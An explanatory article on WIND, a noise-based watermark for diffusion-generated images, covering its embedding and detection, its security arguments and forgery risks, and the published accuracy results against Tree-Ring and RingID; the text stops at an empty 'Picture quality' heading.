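# WIND (Hidden in the Noise): a two-stage watermark for diffusion-generated images

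## How WIND marks an image and finds the mark again

A digital watermark is a hidden signal in a picture that lets someone who knows the secret recognise the picture later. Companies that run image generators may want one to show that a picture came from their model. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* that China requires watermarks on AI-generated content and that the European Union's AI Act includes machine-readable watermarks among its transparency requirements.

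*Hidden in the Noise* (Arabi, Feuer and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) proposed WIND, a watermark for images from diffusion models, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. A diffusion model starts every image from an array of random numbers, called the initial noise. With WIND, the model's owner takes this noise from a long secret list. To check an image later, the owner runs the model backwards to estimate the image's initial noise, then looks for a match in the list. Searching a long list is slow, so WIND also adds a pattern to the noise that shows which part of the list to search.

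### The owner and the attacker

The owner keeps the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) private and sells images through an API, an interface that takes a customer's prompt and returns an image. Later, the owner may want to check whether an image found online carries the mark at all, which *RingID*, by Ci, Yang and colleagues, calls verification. If the owner has handed out many different marks, or keys, they may also want to know which key the image carries, which *RingID* calls identification. Identification is harder because the detector has to distinguish the keys from one another as well as from no key. In WIND, only the owner can do either task, because detection requires both the private weights and a secret.

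The attacker is an ordinary customer who generates one or more pictures through the API. A removal attack alters a marked picture until the detector no longer finds the mark, for instance to pass off a fake photograph as real. A forgery attack puts the owner's mark on a picture that the owner's model did not make. Arabi and colleagues consider forgery often more worrying, because the owner can suffer severe damage if the mark turns up on illegal content.

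Earlier work had concentrated on watermark removal. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) includes a "forger" in its threat model, but she only edits a picture heavily to escape detection and then claims it as her own. Much of WIND's design follows from defending against forgery as well.

### From noise to image, and back

During training, a diffusion model sees real images mixed with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise (random numbers that follow the bell curve), and a network learns to predict the noise in each mixture. At noise level $t$ the mixture is

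$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ the noise. As $t$ grows, the image's weight $a_t$ shrinks towards 0 and the noise's weight $b_t$ rises towards 1. To generate a picture, the model starts at the top level, $x_T$, with nothing but noise. The network predicts the noise in $x_t$, and solving the equation for $x_0$ gives a rough guess at the clean image. The sampler then mixes that guess with the predicted noise again, at the slightly lower level $t-1$, and repeats. DDIM, a widely used sampler, adds no fresh randomness on the way down. The same initial noise with the same prompt and settings therefore always yields the same picture, and watermarks in the noise depend on this.

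Stable Diffusion does all of this in a compressed representation called the latent. A decoder turns the finished latent into a picture, and an encoder maps pictures back to latents. In the version Ci and colleagues used, the latent is a 64 × 64 grid with four channels, so the initial noise has 16,384 numbers.

Running the process backwards is called inversion. The owner encodes the picture and works from $x_0$ to $x_T$ one step at a time. Undoing the step from $x_{t+1}$ to $x_t$ exactly requires the network's prediction at $x_{t+1}$, but $x_{t+1}$ is not yet known. DDIM inversion uses the prediction at $x_t$ instead and assumes that the two are nearly equal, which adds a small error at each step. Errors also arise because the encoder does not exactly undo the decoder, and because the owner usually doesn't know the customer's prompt, how strongly it steered the model or how many steps the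 sampler took. Someone may also have compressed or cropped the picture.

Wen and colleagues found that inversion works well enough even without the prompt. Arabi and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between the initial noise and the reconstructed noise. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrays of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated noises. The reconstructed noise is therefore a recognisable but imperfect copy, and a watermark in the noise has to remain detectable despite the difference.

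### Earlier marks in the noise

Tree-Ring, by Wen and colleagues, pioneered this approach. It uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an array as a sum of waves, usually with the longest waves at the centre of the transformed array. Tree-Ring transforms the initial noise, overwrites a disc at the centre with a key, transforms the result back and runs the model on it. In one version, the key is a set of concentric rings, each with a single constant value. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, which leaves the rings unchanged, so in principle the key survives rotation. To detect the mark, the owner inverts the picture to reconstruct the noise, transforms that noise and measures the average distance between the disc and the key. If the distance is small enough, the picture counts as marked.

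The first weakness is that noise with rings in it is no longer ordinary Gaussian noise. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024), from the same four researchers as RingID, found that Tree-Ring is vulnerable because it leaves large ripple-like patterns that do not depend on what a picture shows. Averaging many pictures cancels out their content and leaves the ripples, so an attacker can estimate the pattern without knowing how the watermark works, then use that estimate to remove or forge the watermark.

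Tree-Ring also has trouble with more than a handful of keys. Ci and colleagues traced part of this to the inverse Fourier transform. The model needs real numbers as input, but the inverse transform gives real numbers only if the transformed array has a certain symmetry. Tree-Ring's overwritten disc breaks that symmetry, and the method discards the imaginary part of the result. In a simplified setting, Ci and colleagues derive that this multiplies the expected distance between a marked picture and its key by $\sqrt{3}/2$, or about 0.87. This helps verification, because the distance doesn't shrink for unmarked pictures, but it doesn't help identify which key was used, because the distance shrinks equally for every key. The ring values, which Tree-Ring draws at random, are also too similar from key to key.

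RingID, Ci and colleagues' own method, repairs much of this. It writes the rings only into the real part of the transform and centres them exactly, which preserves the symmetry, so inverting the transform loses none of the pattern. Each ring takes the value +64 or −64. For a 64 × 64 array of standard Gaussian numbers, 64 is the typical size of a Fourier coefficient, so these values do not stand out too much. Eleven rings give $2^{11}$ = 2,048 patterns. RingID also shifts the pattern's energy from the corners of the noise array, where a rotation would cut it off, to the middle. It puts a second key, made of fixed Gaussian noise, into another channel, because noise keys survive some alterations that rings do not.

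Cropping remains a problem because enlarging a cropped picture contracts its Fourier transform, which puts the rings at the wrong radii. RingID's patterns are also still fixed, which leaves them open to averaging, and 2,048 of them is not many for a service with millions of pictures. WIND required far more keys, and they had to leave no common trace.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, dealt with the trace differently. Their method hides a message of 256 bits, which can stand for a particular user, in noise that still looks Gaussian. It repeats the message 64 times to fill all 16,384 places in the latent and encrypts the result with a secret key, so that the bits look like coin flips. Each encrypted bit $i$ then selects one half of the bell curve, and the method draws a number at random within that half:

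$$z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{u+i}{2}\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. A 0 gives a negative number and a 1 a positive one. Fair coin flips choose between the halves equally often, so the numbers as a whole follow the ordinary bell curve. To read the message the owner inverts the picture, takes the sign of each number, decrypts, and lets the 64 copies of each bit vote.

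This works for a single picture, but when one user makes many with the same key and message, the encrypted bits repeat in every picture, and so do the signs of all 16,384 numbers. Arabi and colleagues argue that Gaussian Shading is therefore distortion-free for one image but not for a set, meaning that a batch of one user's pictures does not follow the same probability distribution as a batch of unmarked ones. An attacker with enough of these pictures can use averaging here too. *FARI* (2026) lists PRC-Watermark and Gaussian Shading++ as later attempts to fix the reuse of keys.

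### Making a marked image

WIND uses so many initial noises that few images share one. The owner first chooses the number of noises $N$, the number of groups $M$, and a salt $s$, a long random string kept secret. In the main tests, Arabi and colleagues used 100,000 noises in 128 or 2,048 groups. When a prompt arrives, the owner's software does the following.

1. It draws an index $i$ at random from the $N$ possible ones.
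2. It computes the group, $g = i \bmod M$, which is the remainder when $M$ divides $i$.
3. It feeds $i$ and the salt into a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles them into a number, the seed.
4. It starts a pseudorandom generator from that seed and draws the initial noise $z_i$ from the standard Gaussian distribution.
5. It adds the Fourier pattern of group $g$ to $z_i$.
6. It runs the diffusion model from this noise with the customer's prompt and returns the picture.

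The hash in step 3 makes the list both secret and reproducible. Anyone with the salt can compute every noise on the list, but someone without it has no practical way to do so, even if they know the algorithm and one index with its noise, provided the hash function is sound. The owner can regenerate any noise from the salt, so they don't have to store the noises. Storing 100,000 noises would take about 6.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

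In step 5, Arabi and colleagues use RingID's patterns unchanged, but only to identify groups. The proof that an image belongs to the owner comes from the underlying noise. The group identifier is also the only part of the procedure that makes the initial noise differ from what the model would normally receive. An owner who cares more about leaving images undisturbed than about detecting the mark quickly can omit the identifier or use another watermark to identify the group.

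Arabi and colleagues treat generation followed by inversion as a noisy channel, like a bad telephone line, and each initial noise $z_i$ as a random code word sent through it. They credit the idea to Claude Shannon's 1949 work on communication. The owner can convey information by deciding what each index stands for, such as which model made the picture, whereas Gaussian Shading encodes a message bit by bit in the noise itself.

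### Finding the mark again

To detect the mark, the owner's software inverts the picture with the private weights to reconstruct its initial noise. It compares this noise with each group's pattern in Fourier space and picks the closest group. It then removes that group's pattern from the reconstructed noise and compares the result with each of the group's noises, which it regenerates from the salt. If one is close enough, the picture counts as marked, and the index of that noise identifies it. Rotation or cropping would otherwise spoil the comparison, so the software also tries rotations at two-degree intervals and a sliding window for crops.

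In principle, two noises are close enough if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, for which Arabi and colleagues suggest 0.5. (They write "below" at one point but must mean "above", since their algorithm looks for noises "closer than" the threshold.) In their experiments they measured straight-line distance instead. This makes little difference to which candidate is chosen, because Gaussian arrays of this size all have nearly the same length, and among arrays of equal length the nearest also has the highest cosine similarity.

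The detector has two versions. WIND-fast searches only the group indicated by the group identifier. WIND-full searches that group first and, if it finds no match, searches all $N$ noises. If cropping or a deliberate attack has damaged the ring pattern, WIND-fast searches the wrong group and misses the mark. WIND-full can still find it if the noise underneath has survived.

A forger can copy the ring pattern onto another picture, but the pattern only leads the detector to a group of secret noises, and the picture must still match one of them. This protection depends on a threshold for how close the match must be. In the experiments, WIND-full had no threshold and returned the nearest noise, so those tests measure how well it picks the right noise for a marked picture (identification). An owner who wants to know whether a picture is marked at all has to set a threshold.

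### A worked example

Suppose there are 100,000 noises in 2,048 groups, and the software draws index 70,000. Dividing 70,000 by 2,048 leaves a remainder of 368, so the picture carries the ring pattern of group 368. That group contains 49 noises, with indices 368, 2,416, 4,464 and so on in steps of 2,048 up to 98,672.

When the picture turns up again, the detector inverts it and compares its rings with the 2,048 patterns. If group 368 is the closest match, WIND-fast regenerates and compares that group's 49 noises, and number 70,000 should stand out clearly from the other 48. If someone has cropped the picture, its rings may match group 369 instead. The 2,048 groups use every combination of plus and minus on the eleven rings, so misreading one ring can be enough to select the wrong group. In this case, none of the noises in group 369 matches, and WIND-fast reports no mark. WIND-full goes on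 to check the rest of the list until it reaches number 70,000.

With 128 groups, index 70,000 falls in group 112, and each group holds about 781 noises. The second stage makes roughly sixteen times as many comparisons, but the first has to distinguish only 128 patterns. The full search covers up to 100,000 noises in either case. Arabi and colleagues point out that standard approximate nearest-neighbour methods could shorten it considerably, though these need extra memory.

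### Marking a photograph or another model's picture

WIND can also mark images that the owner's model didn't generate, such as photographs and pictures from other generators. These images didn't start from one of the owner's secret noises, so WIND uses inpainting, in which a diffusion model redraws all or part of an image to fit what was there before. The owner starts the inpainting from one of the secret noises, so the redrawn picture comes from that noise but still looks much like the original. To detect the mark, the owner inverts the redrawn picture and searches for the noise, as before.

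Arabi and colleagues describe this procedure only briefly, but they mention that the owner can limit it to selected parts of the picture, which leaves fine detail elsewhere unchanged. Some redrawing is still unavoidable, so the marked version of a photograph always differs a little from the original.

ZoDiac, an earlier method for existing images, works in the opposite direction, from picture to noise. Cao and colleagues explain that it first inverts the picture to find a noise that would produce it, writes a Tree-Ring-like pattern into that noise, and then adjusts the noise over many rounds until the regenerated picture resembles the original. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) therefore classes it as a post-hoc watermark, meaning one added after the picture is finished. WIND takes its noise from the owner's list instead of from a picture, and the noise itself is the mark.

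When the mark is added by inpainting, a match shows only that the picture passed through the owner's model; it may have originated elsewhere. An owner who marks both generated and inpainted pictures could reserve some indices for inpainting, so that the owner can tell from the index which kind a picture is.

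## What the mathematics guarantees

### Why unrelated noises almost never match

A picture unrelated to the owner's model must not match any noise on the owner's list. A chance match is unlikely because the initial noise for a 512 × 512 Stable Diffusion image is an array of 16,384 numbers. Two random arrays of that size almost never point in roughly the same direction, though two random arrows on a sheet of paper often do.

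To see how rarely, take the noise reconstructed from an unrelated picture, scale it to length 1 and call it $u$. Its cosine similarity to a secret noise $z$ is

$$\cos(u,z)=\frac{u_1z_1+u_2z_2+\dots+u_dz_d}{\lVert z\rVert},\qquad d=16{,}384.$$

The numerator is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the sum follows the same standard bell curve as each number in $z$. The denominator, the length of $z$, is always close to $\sqrt{d}$ = 128. The similarity therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1/128, or about 0.008. A threshold $\tau$ of 0.5 lies 64 standard deviations out, and the usual bound on the tail of a bell curve gives

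$$P(\cos\ge\tau)\;\le\; e^{-\tau^2/2\sigma^2}=e^{-2048}\approx 10^{-889}.$$

Checking all 100,000 noises multiplies the bound for one comparison by 100,000, to 10⁻⁸⁸⁴. The search for crops weakens the bound more, because a smaller window holds fewer numbers. If the 32-wide window in WIND's detector is measured in latent cells, it holds 4,096 numbers, and the bound for one comparison rises to about 10⁻²²². The total over every rotation, window and noise is still below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

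The derivation assumes only that $u$ does not depend on $z$, so it covers photographs, drawings and pictures from other models. It doesn't cover a forgery made from a marked picture, because the forgery depends on $z$.

Arabi and colleagues print a far weaker bound, 10⁻¹⁹. They report the standard deviation for unrelated noises as 0.008 in one table and 0.053 in another, and they calculate the bound from the larger figure. The second table also gives 0.053 for correctly matched noises, so the figure for unrelated noises may be a copying error. The printed formula also lacks the minus sign in the exponent, even in the published ICLR version, so it gives about 2 × 10¹⁹, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Their conclusion holds despite these problems, because even at 10⁻¹⁹ per comparison, a search of 100,000 noises would produce one false match in 100 trillion pictures.

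With the correct standard deviation, a threshold of 0.073 would already reduce the probability of a chance match to 10⁻¹⁹. The reason to set it as high as 0.5 is to reject forgeries, since those made with a proxy model score well above zero.

*NoisePrints* (Goren, Katzir and colleagues, 2025), a related scheme that also derives noise from a hashed seed, does set its threshold by the rate of chance matches. It handles forgeries through a separate dispute procedure, in which each claimant's seed must also match the other claimant's picture.

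### How much information the noise can carry

The bound limits false alarms, but the owner also needs marked pictures to match the right noise. Here the comparison with Shannon's work helps. If generation followed by inversion is a noisy channel, it has a capacity, and randomly chosen code words stay distinguishable as long as their number is below the limit this capacity sets. Suppose that inversion errors act like independent Gaussian noise on each number, and that the initial and reconstructed noises have cosine similarity $\rho$. The channel can then carry

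$$C=-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$$

bits per number. At the measured similarity of 0.89 this is about 1.1 bits, or some 18,000 bits for the whole latent. An index on a list of 100,000 needs only 17. Even at a similarity of 0.1, the formula leaves about 119 bits, so a picture can lose most of its resemblance to the initial noise and still be identifiable.

Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, also treat inversion errors as Gaussian noise, and their predictions agreed well with tests on Sana, a recent model. But when they cropped pictures to 50%, the error in the reconstructed noise had a variance of about 2 in two of three models, as expected for the difference between two unrelated noises that each have variance 1. Unless the detector first realigns the picture, as WIND's tries to, it recovers almost nothing of the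 original noise.

In practice, search time limits WIND. A random code has no structure that lets the owner decode the index directly from the noise, so the simplest detector compares the noise with every candidate. With Gaussian Shading, the owner can decode the message directly.

Shannon's theory is also of little help against a deliberate attack. *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography* (Cox, Doërr and Furon, 2006) argues that watermarking is fundamentally a form of communication, but notes that communications engineers usually assume errors arise naturally. An attacker can instead choose the errors that do the most damage.

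### Distortion-free until noises repeat

Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, call a watermark distortion-free if a single output, averaged over the secret key, follows the model's original distribution. The diffusion model turns a noise and a prompt into a picture by a fixed rule. Without the group pattern, WIND draws its noise from the same standard Gaussian distribution as an unmarked model, so its pictures have the same distribution too. WIND's noises are only pseudorandom, but no feasible computation should reveal the difference. The argument does not extend to noise with a group pattern.

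The guarantee holds when averaged over the secret key, but the owner chooses the salt only once, and from then on the model has only $N$ noises to start from. With $N$ = 100,000, a given prompt with fixed settings can produce at most 100,000 different pictures.

Arabi and colleagues observe that an owner who makes fewer than $N$ images can use each noise at most once. But because their algorithm draws each index at random, it may draw the same one twice. This is the birthday problem, and the chance of no repeat after $k$ images is

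$$\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{N}\right)\approx e^{-k^2/2N}.$$

With 100,000 noises, the probability that no noise has been repeated falls below one half at $k$ = 373 images. After 1,000 images it is under 1%, and the expected number of image pairs that share a noise is about five. After a million images, the owner has used each noise ten times on average.

Someone who generates 373 images from one prompt with the same settings will more likely than not get at least two that are identical. A model that draws fresh noise each time would practically never produce such a duplicate. WIND therefore does not meet the stricter standard that Yossef and colleagues call undetectability, which requires that no efficient observer without the key can tell marked outputs from ordinary ones.

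Even if the prompts differ, pictures made from the same noise are correlated, and an attacker could look for that correlation by averaging them. But ten pictures are few to average, and the attacker would first have to work out which ten share the same noise. The group patterns recur far more often. With 2,048 groups, each pattern appears in about 490 of every million pictures.

An owner could avoid repeats for the first 100,000 images by using the noises in list order. A longer list would also make repeats less likely, but with random draws, $N$ would have to be about 700 billion for an even chance of no repeats in a million images. The chance of a false match would still be negligible with a list that long, but the search would be much slower. Arabi and colleagues expect fast search methods to handle tens of millions of noises.

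### What the hash function protects

In Theorem 4.1, Arabi and colleagues set out to show that learning one of the secret noises does not expose the others. They assume that the hash function is unbroken and that the salt $s$ is long, random and secret. They conclude that an attacker who has the index $i$, its group, its noise $z_i$ and even its seed (the hash function's output) still cannot recover the salt or produce the noise for any other index.

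The proof uses three standard properties of a cryptographic hash function:

- Pre-image resistance: nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output.
- Second pre-image resistance: given one input, nobody can feasibly find another with the same output.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two inputs with the same output.

The salt is safe because recovering it from the seed would mean finding a pre-image. Knowing $i$ doesn't help, since the salt is too long to guess. For the other noises, Arabi and colleagues rely on the remaining two properties, and here the proof has a gap. These properties prevent an attacker from finding two indices with the same seed, but the attacker wants to predict the seed of a different index, and none of the three properties rules that out. To see this, take a good hash function $h$ and build a new one:

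$$h'(i,s)=\big(i,\;h(s)\big).$$

The new function has all three properties, because breaking any of them would mean breaking $h$. But anyone who sees the seed for index 5, $(5, h(s))$, can write down the seed for index 6, $(6, h(s))$.

A stronger assumption about the hash function fixes the problem. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes the usual one, which is that the function is pseudorandom. This means that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish its outputs from random ones. Cryptographers widely assume that HMAC, a standard way of combining a hash function with a secret key, has this property. If WIND uses such a function with the salt as its key, the seeds an attacker has seen do not help predict another, and the theorem's conclusion holds.

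### Why the model has to stay private

The detector accepts any noise on the list, so a forger may need only one, recovered from a single marked picture. Arabi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule this out. The theorem does limit the damage, since the forger gets one index and not the whole list.

The false-match calculation shows that an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing a noise. But a watermarked image contains a lot of information about its own noise, which the owner extracts by inversion. The hash function does not stop an attacker from doing the same. Lee and colleagues note that generating an image with a latent diffusion model is not a one-way function in the cryptographic sense. WIND therefore relies on the attacker not having the private weights.

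Arabi and colleagues argue that inverting a model accurately is about as hard as copying its generation process, so an attacker who could do it would in effect have stolen the model. They suggest that the watermark would then hardly matter. They concede that approximate inversion might be easier than theft, that they have tested their assumption against only some attacks, and that it needs a better mathematical formulation.

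Approximate inversion is the more serious worry because the forger needs only a cosine similarity above the threshold. Cox and colleagues made the same point about an older type of watermark that hides a secret sequence in the picture. A cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless, but an estimate of the sequence with a correlation of 0.4 was enough to remove the watermark while keeping the picture looking good.

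Parts of a "private" model may be public. Goren and colleagues report that DALL·E 3 uses the same encoder and decoder as Stable Diffusion, and that Wan and Qwen-Image share theirs with each other. They also found that a picture's latent is noticeably correlated with its initial noise, even without inversion. Someone with only the public encoder can therefore get some information about the noise, but this alone does not show that they could forge the mark.

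If the weights leak, WIND has no other defence. *SEAL* (Arabi, Witter and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by four of WIND's five authors, gave the attacker the private model, and WIND scored 0.000 out of 1 at rejecting the resulting forgeries. An owner could still compare a suspicious picture with a record of past generations, as the original WIND paper suggests, but that record grows with every picture and must itself be protected.

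### Forging a mark without the key

Gesny and Giboulot argue that cryptographic security does not prevent forgery. In their scenario, each customer has a secret message, and an attacker who has obtained another customer's pictures wants to impersonate that customer. The attacker knows everything about the system except the key and can recover the noise from each picture. The owner never allows the same noise twice, so the attacker cannot simply reuse the recovered noise.

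An attacker with a single watermarked picture can forge the watermark of either Gaussian Shading or PRC, a later method based on error-correcting codes. The attacker can copy the signs of the picture's noise, which hold the encrypted message, draw new magnitudes and generate a new picture. The owner then decodes the victim's message from the new picture. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can copy the message without decrypting it.

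Much of this carries over to WIND. The salt protects a noise only until an attacker recovers it from a picture. Banning exact reuse would not help, because the attacker could make a new noise with the same signs as the secret one and independent magnitudes. The expected cosine similarity between the two is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. If imperfect inversion multiplies this by the usual 0.89, the result is about 0.57, still above the threshold of 0.5. The important difference is that Gesny and Giboulot assume the attacker can invert pictures accurately, whereas Arabi and colleagues assume that only the owner can.

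Gesny and Giboulot also object that an owner with many keys cannot tell which one to use on a picture of unknown origin. They argue that giving each customer a key does not help, because the owner would have to know who made the picture before decoding it. This objection is weaker against WIND, which tries all the keys. A wrong noise almost never matches, so the search takes time but leaves little ambiguity.

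Tracing pictures to customers is harder. With 1,000 customers and 100,000 noises, the owner could reserve 100 noises for each customer, and a match would identify the customer. But a customer's first 13 pictures would more likely than not include two made from the same noise, and the customer could never get more than 100 different pictures from one prompt. If all customers shared the full list, each would see fewer repeats, but after a million pictures in total, a match would point to about ten pictures, possibly from ten different customers.

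## What the authors' experiments found, and how Tree-Ring compares

Arabi and colleagues ran their main tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 50 steps to generate each picture and 50 to invert it. They then altered each picture in one of six ways: rotation by 75 degrees, JPEG compression at quality 25, 75% random cropping followed by rescaling, blurring, added Gaussian noise, or a random change in brightness. In the identification task, the detector had to pick the right key from the full set.

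### Picking one key out of many

The averages in this table cover unaltered pictures and all six alterations. For WIND, each secret noise counts as a key.

| Method | Keys | Average accuracy | After cropping | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 32 | 0.404 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Tree-Ring | 2,048 | 0.066 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RingID | 32 | 0.926 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| RingID | 2,048 | 0.819 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
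| WIND-fast, 2,048 groups | 100,000 | 0.814 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| WIND-full, 2,048 groups | 100,000 | 0.969 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

WIND-full picked the right noise out of 100,000 more often than RingID picked the right pattern out of 32. WIND-fast did about as well as RingID did with 2,048 keys. With 128 groups instead of 2,048, WIND-fast's average rose to 0.887 and WIND-full's fell to 0.947.

The Tree-Ring and RingID figures exactly match those in the RingID paper by Ci and colleagues, so Arabi and colleagues appear to have copied them instead of repeating the tests. The comparison is still reasonable because both papers used Stable Diffusion 2, 50 steps and the same six alterations.

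The individual accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests a small sample of about 100 pictures per condition. If so, chance could move a score near 0.9 by about six points either way. WIND scored 0.88 under rotation in one 50-step test and 0.93 in another. Gaps of that size mean little, but WIND-full's lead under cropping is far too large to be due to chance.

### Cropping and rotation

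WIND-fast fails on cropped pictures because it marks groups with RingID's pattern, which cropping disrupts. Its accuracy on these pictures was 0.06, while WIND-full, which searches the whole list, reached 0.93. With only 128 patterns to tell apart, WIND-fast reached 0.47 and WIND-full 0.85.

The full search hardly helped with rotated pictures. Accuracy rose from 0.87 to 0.88 with 2,048 groups and stayed at 0.78 with 128. WIND-full would have corrected a wrong group, so in the remaining failures the noise itself must have failed to match. One possible cause is that the detector searches in two-degree steps. If the steps start at zero, a 75-degree rotation is one degree from the nearest step. At the edge of a 64 × 64 grid, one degree shifts the noise by about half a cell, and neighbouring cells hold unrelated numbers. RingID scored 0.98 under rotation with 128 keys, so WIND's extra stage can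 make results worse for this alteration.

Other settings mattered less. WIND averaged 0.934 with 20 steps instead of 50, and 0.980 with 100 steps. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector found the right noise among 10,000 in 97% of cases.

### Tree-Ring's original task

Tree-Ring scored low on a task it was not designed for. Wen and colleagues designed it for verification, and in 2023 they left open whether it could give every user a separate key.

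They measured verification in two ways. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random marked picture as more likely to be marked than a random unmarked one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives is the share of marked pictures the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a hundred. On unaltered pictures, Tree-Ring scored 1.000 on both. Averaged over unaltered pictures and the same six alterations, it scored 0.975 and 0.694. RivaGAN, the best of the older methods in that test, scored 0.854 and 0.448.

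Part of Tree-Ring's success came from the accidental shift that brings marked pictures closer to every key. In their *Supplementary Material for RingID*, Ci, Yang and colleagues measured its contribution by shifting the unmarked pictures by the same amount. The AUC then fell from 0.935 to 0.728 under rotation and from 0.961 to 0.746 under cropping, while the other scores barely moved. The rings alone therefore work poorly under these two alterations, and identification depends entirely on the rings.

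RingID is also better at verification, with an average AUC of 0.995 and a true-positive rate of 0.926 in the same supplement. Lee and Cho (2025) repeated the comparison with eleven alterations and attacks in *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented*. At a 1% false-positive rate, Tree-Ring detected an average of 65.5% of marked pictures generated from MS-COCO photo captions, and RingID detected 99.7%.

Arabi and colleagues report that WIND has an AUC of 0.971 and a true-positive rate of 1.000 at 1% false positives. Either these figures describe different sets of pictures or one of them is wrong. A detector that catches every marked picture at 1% false positives also catches every one at any looser threshold, so its AUC, the area under the curve of true positives against false positives, must be at least 0.99. WIND's advantage over Tree-Ring is therefore well documented for identification but not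 for verification.

### Attempts to remove the mark

A watermark's resistance to ordinary alterations is weak evidence that it will resist a deliberate attack. In *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, none of the distortions tested defeated Tree-Ring's detector, but averaging many pictures did.

Arabi and colleagues found that the averaging attack could remove the ring pattern that identifies a WIND group, or forge it onto other pictures. The attack could not remove or forge the full watermark, because the pictures in a group start from many different noises, which cancel out in the average. WIND-full, the slower detector, still found the right noise after the rings were gone, so an owner who expects this attack needs to use it.

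A regeneration attack adds noise to a marked picture's latent, then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The result looks much like the original, but many watermarks do not survive. One round lowered the average cosine similarity between the initial and reconstructed noise only from 0.888 to 0.824. When Arabi and colleagues repeated the attack up to 50 times, the similarity fell to 0.121, but the detector still picked the right noise out of 10,000 every time.

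The right noise can still be identified at low similarity, because the best of 9,999 wrong candidates typically reaches only about 0.03. After the first ten rounds of the attack, each further ten removed about 30% of the remaining similarity. If that continued, the right noise would match no better than the best wrong candidate after roughly 90 rounds. By then the image might be too altered to be useful to the attacker, since each round moves it further from the original.

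Four other removal attacks succeeded in 1% to 3% of cases, again with 10,000 candidate noises:

- a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows how the detector works (1%)
- a random search for changes that hide the mark (2%)
- an attack that estimates useful changes from repeated queries to the detector (2%)
- a transfer attack, which develops the changes on other watermarking models (3%)

These percentages are the attackers' success rates, as is clear from the paper's text. The caption of the original table mislabels them as the rate of "detecting the correct noise", which would mean that WIND almost always failed. Arabi and colleagues don't report how much each attack changed the pictures, so it is hard to judge how severe the tests were.

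### Forgery with a similar model

To test forgery, Arabi and colleagues simulated an attacker who has one watermarked picture but not the private model's weights. The attacker inverts the picture with a public proxy model to estimate the secret noise, then generates a new picture from that estimate with the same proxy. The owner inverts the new picture with the private model and compares the result with the secret noise.

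The proxy was another version of Stable Diffusion 2, chosen as the closest available match for the private model. The forged picture also used the original prompt, which Arabi and colleagues regard as the best case for the attacker. The average similarity was still only 0.166, with a standard deviation of 0.063. The suggested threshold of 0.5 is 5.3 standard deviations above that average, so if the similarities follow a bell curve, about one such forgery in 17 million would pass.

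### The threshold that stops forgeries also loses marks

The removal and forgery results each look strong on their own, but they depend on different decision rules. Arabi and colleagues do not compare the two, so the comparison here is a new calculation from their figures.

| Picture | Average similarity to the secret noise | Result with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, unaltered | 0.888 | accepted |
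| Regenerated once | 0.824 | accepted |
| Regenerated 10 times | 0.493 | about half rejected |
| Regenerated 20 times | 0.342 | mostly rejected |
| Regenerated 30 times | 0.243 | rejected |
| Regenerated 40 times | 0.170 | rejected |
| Forged with the proxy model | 0.166 | rejected |
| Regenerated 50 times | 0.121 | rejected |

In the removal tests, the detector had no threshold and could identify a picture even at a similarity of 0.121. Without a threshold, it would also match the average forgery to the copied noise, because their similarity of 0.166 is about 21 standard deviations above that of an unrelated noise. A threshold of 0.5 rejects the average forgery but also the average picture that has been regenerated ten times.

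A lower threshold, such as 0.35, would be a better compromise for these attacks. About one forgery in 570 would pass. The detector would still accept roughly 99% of pictures regenerated ten times, if their similarities vary about as much as they do after one round. After 40 rounds, no threshold can separate marked pictures from forgeries, because they score about the same.

The conflict also affects the main accuracy table. WIND-full's 0.93 under cropping is the rate at which the correct noise was the nearest match, and some of those matches may have had a similarity below 0.5. For WIND-fast, the appendix gives a threshold distance of 160 but doesn't make clear which comparison it applies to. If it applies to two whole noises of the usual length, it corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.22, and a fifth of the forgeries would pass.

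Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* that inversion can amplify small changes to a picture, so a strict threshold guarantees detection only if the damage is slight. They count WIND among the affected methods, though they tested others, including Tree-Ring and RingID. Their formula puts an upper limit on how far a recovered mark could drift, which may be much further than it usually does. They also assume that the owner needs a strict threshold to avoid false alarms on unmarked pictures, whereas WIND needs one only to reject forgeries.

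### Detection time

On a single RTX 3090 graphics card, WIND took about 22 seconds per detection, compared with 20 for Tree-Ring and 14 for RingID. All three have to invert the picture, which may account for much of the time.

Arabi and colleagues timed WIND with 100,000 noises in 32 groups (3,125 per group). They used 128 or 2,048 groups in the accuracy tests. They report no separate time for searching the full list, so the 22 seconds may not apply to the detector that reached 0.969.

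### Picture quality

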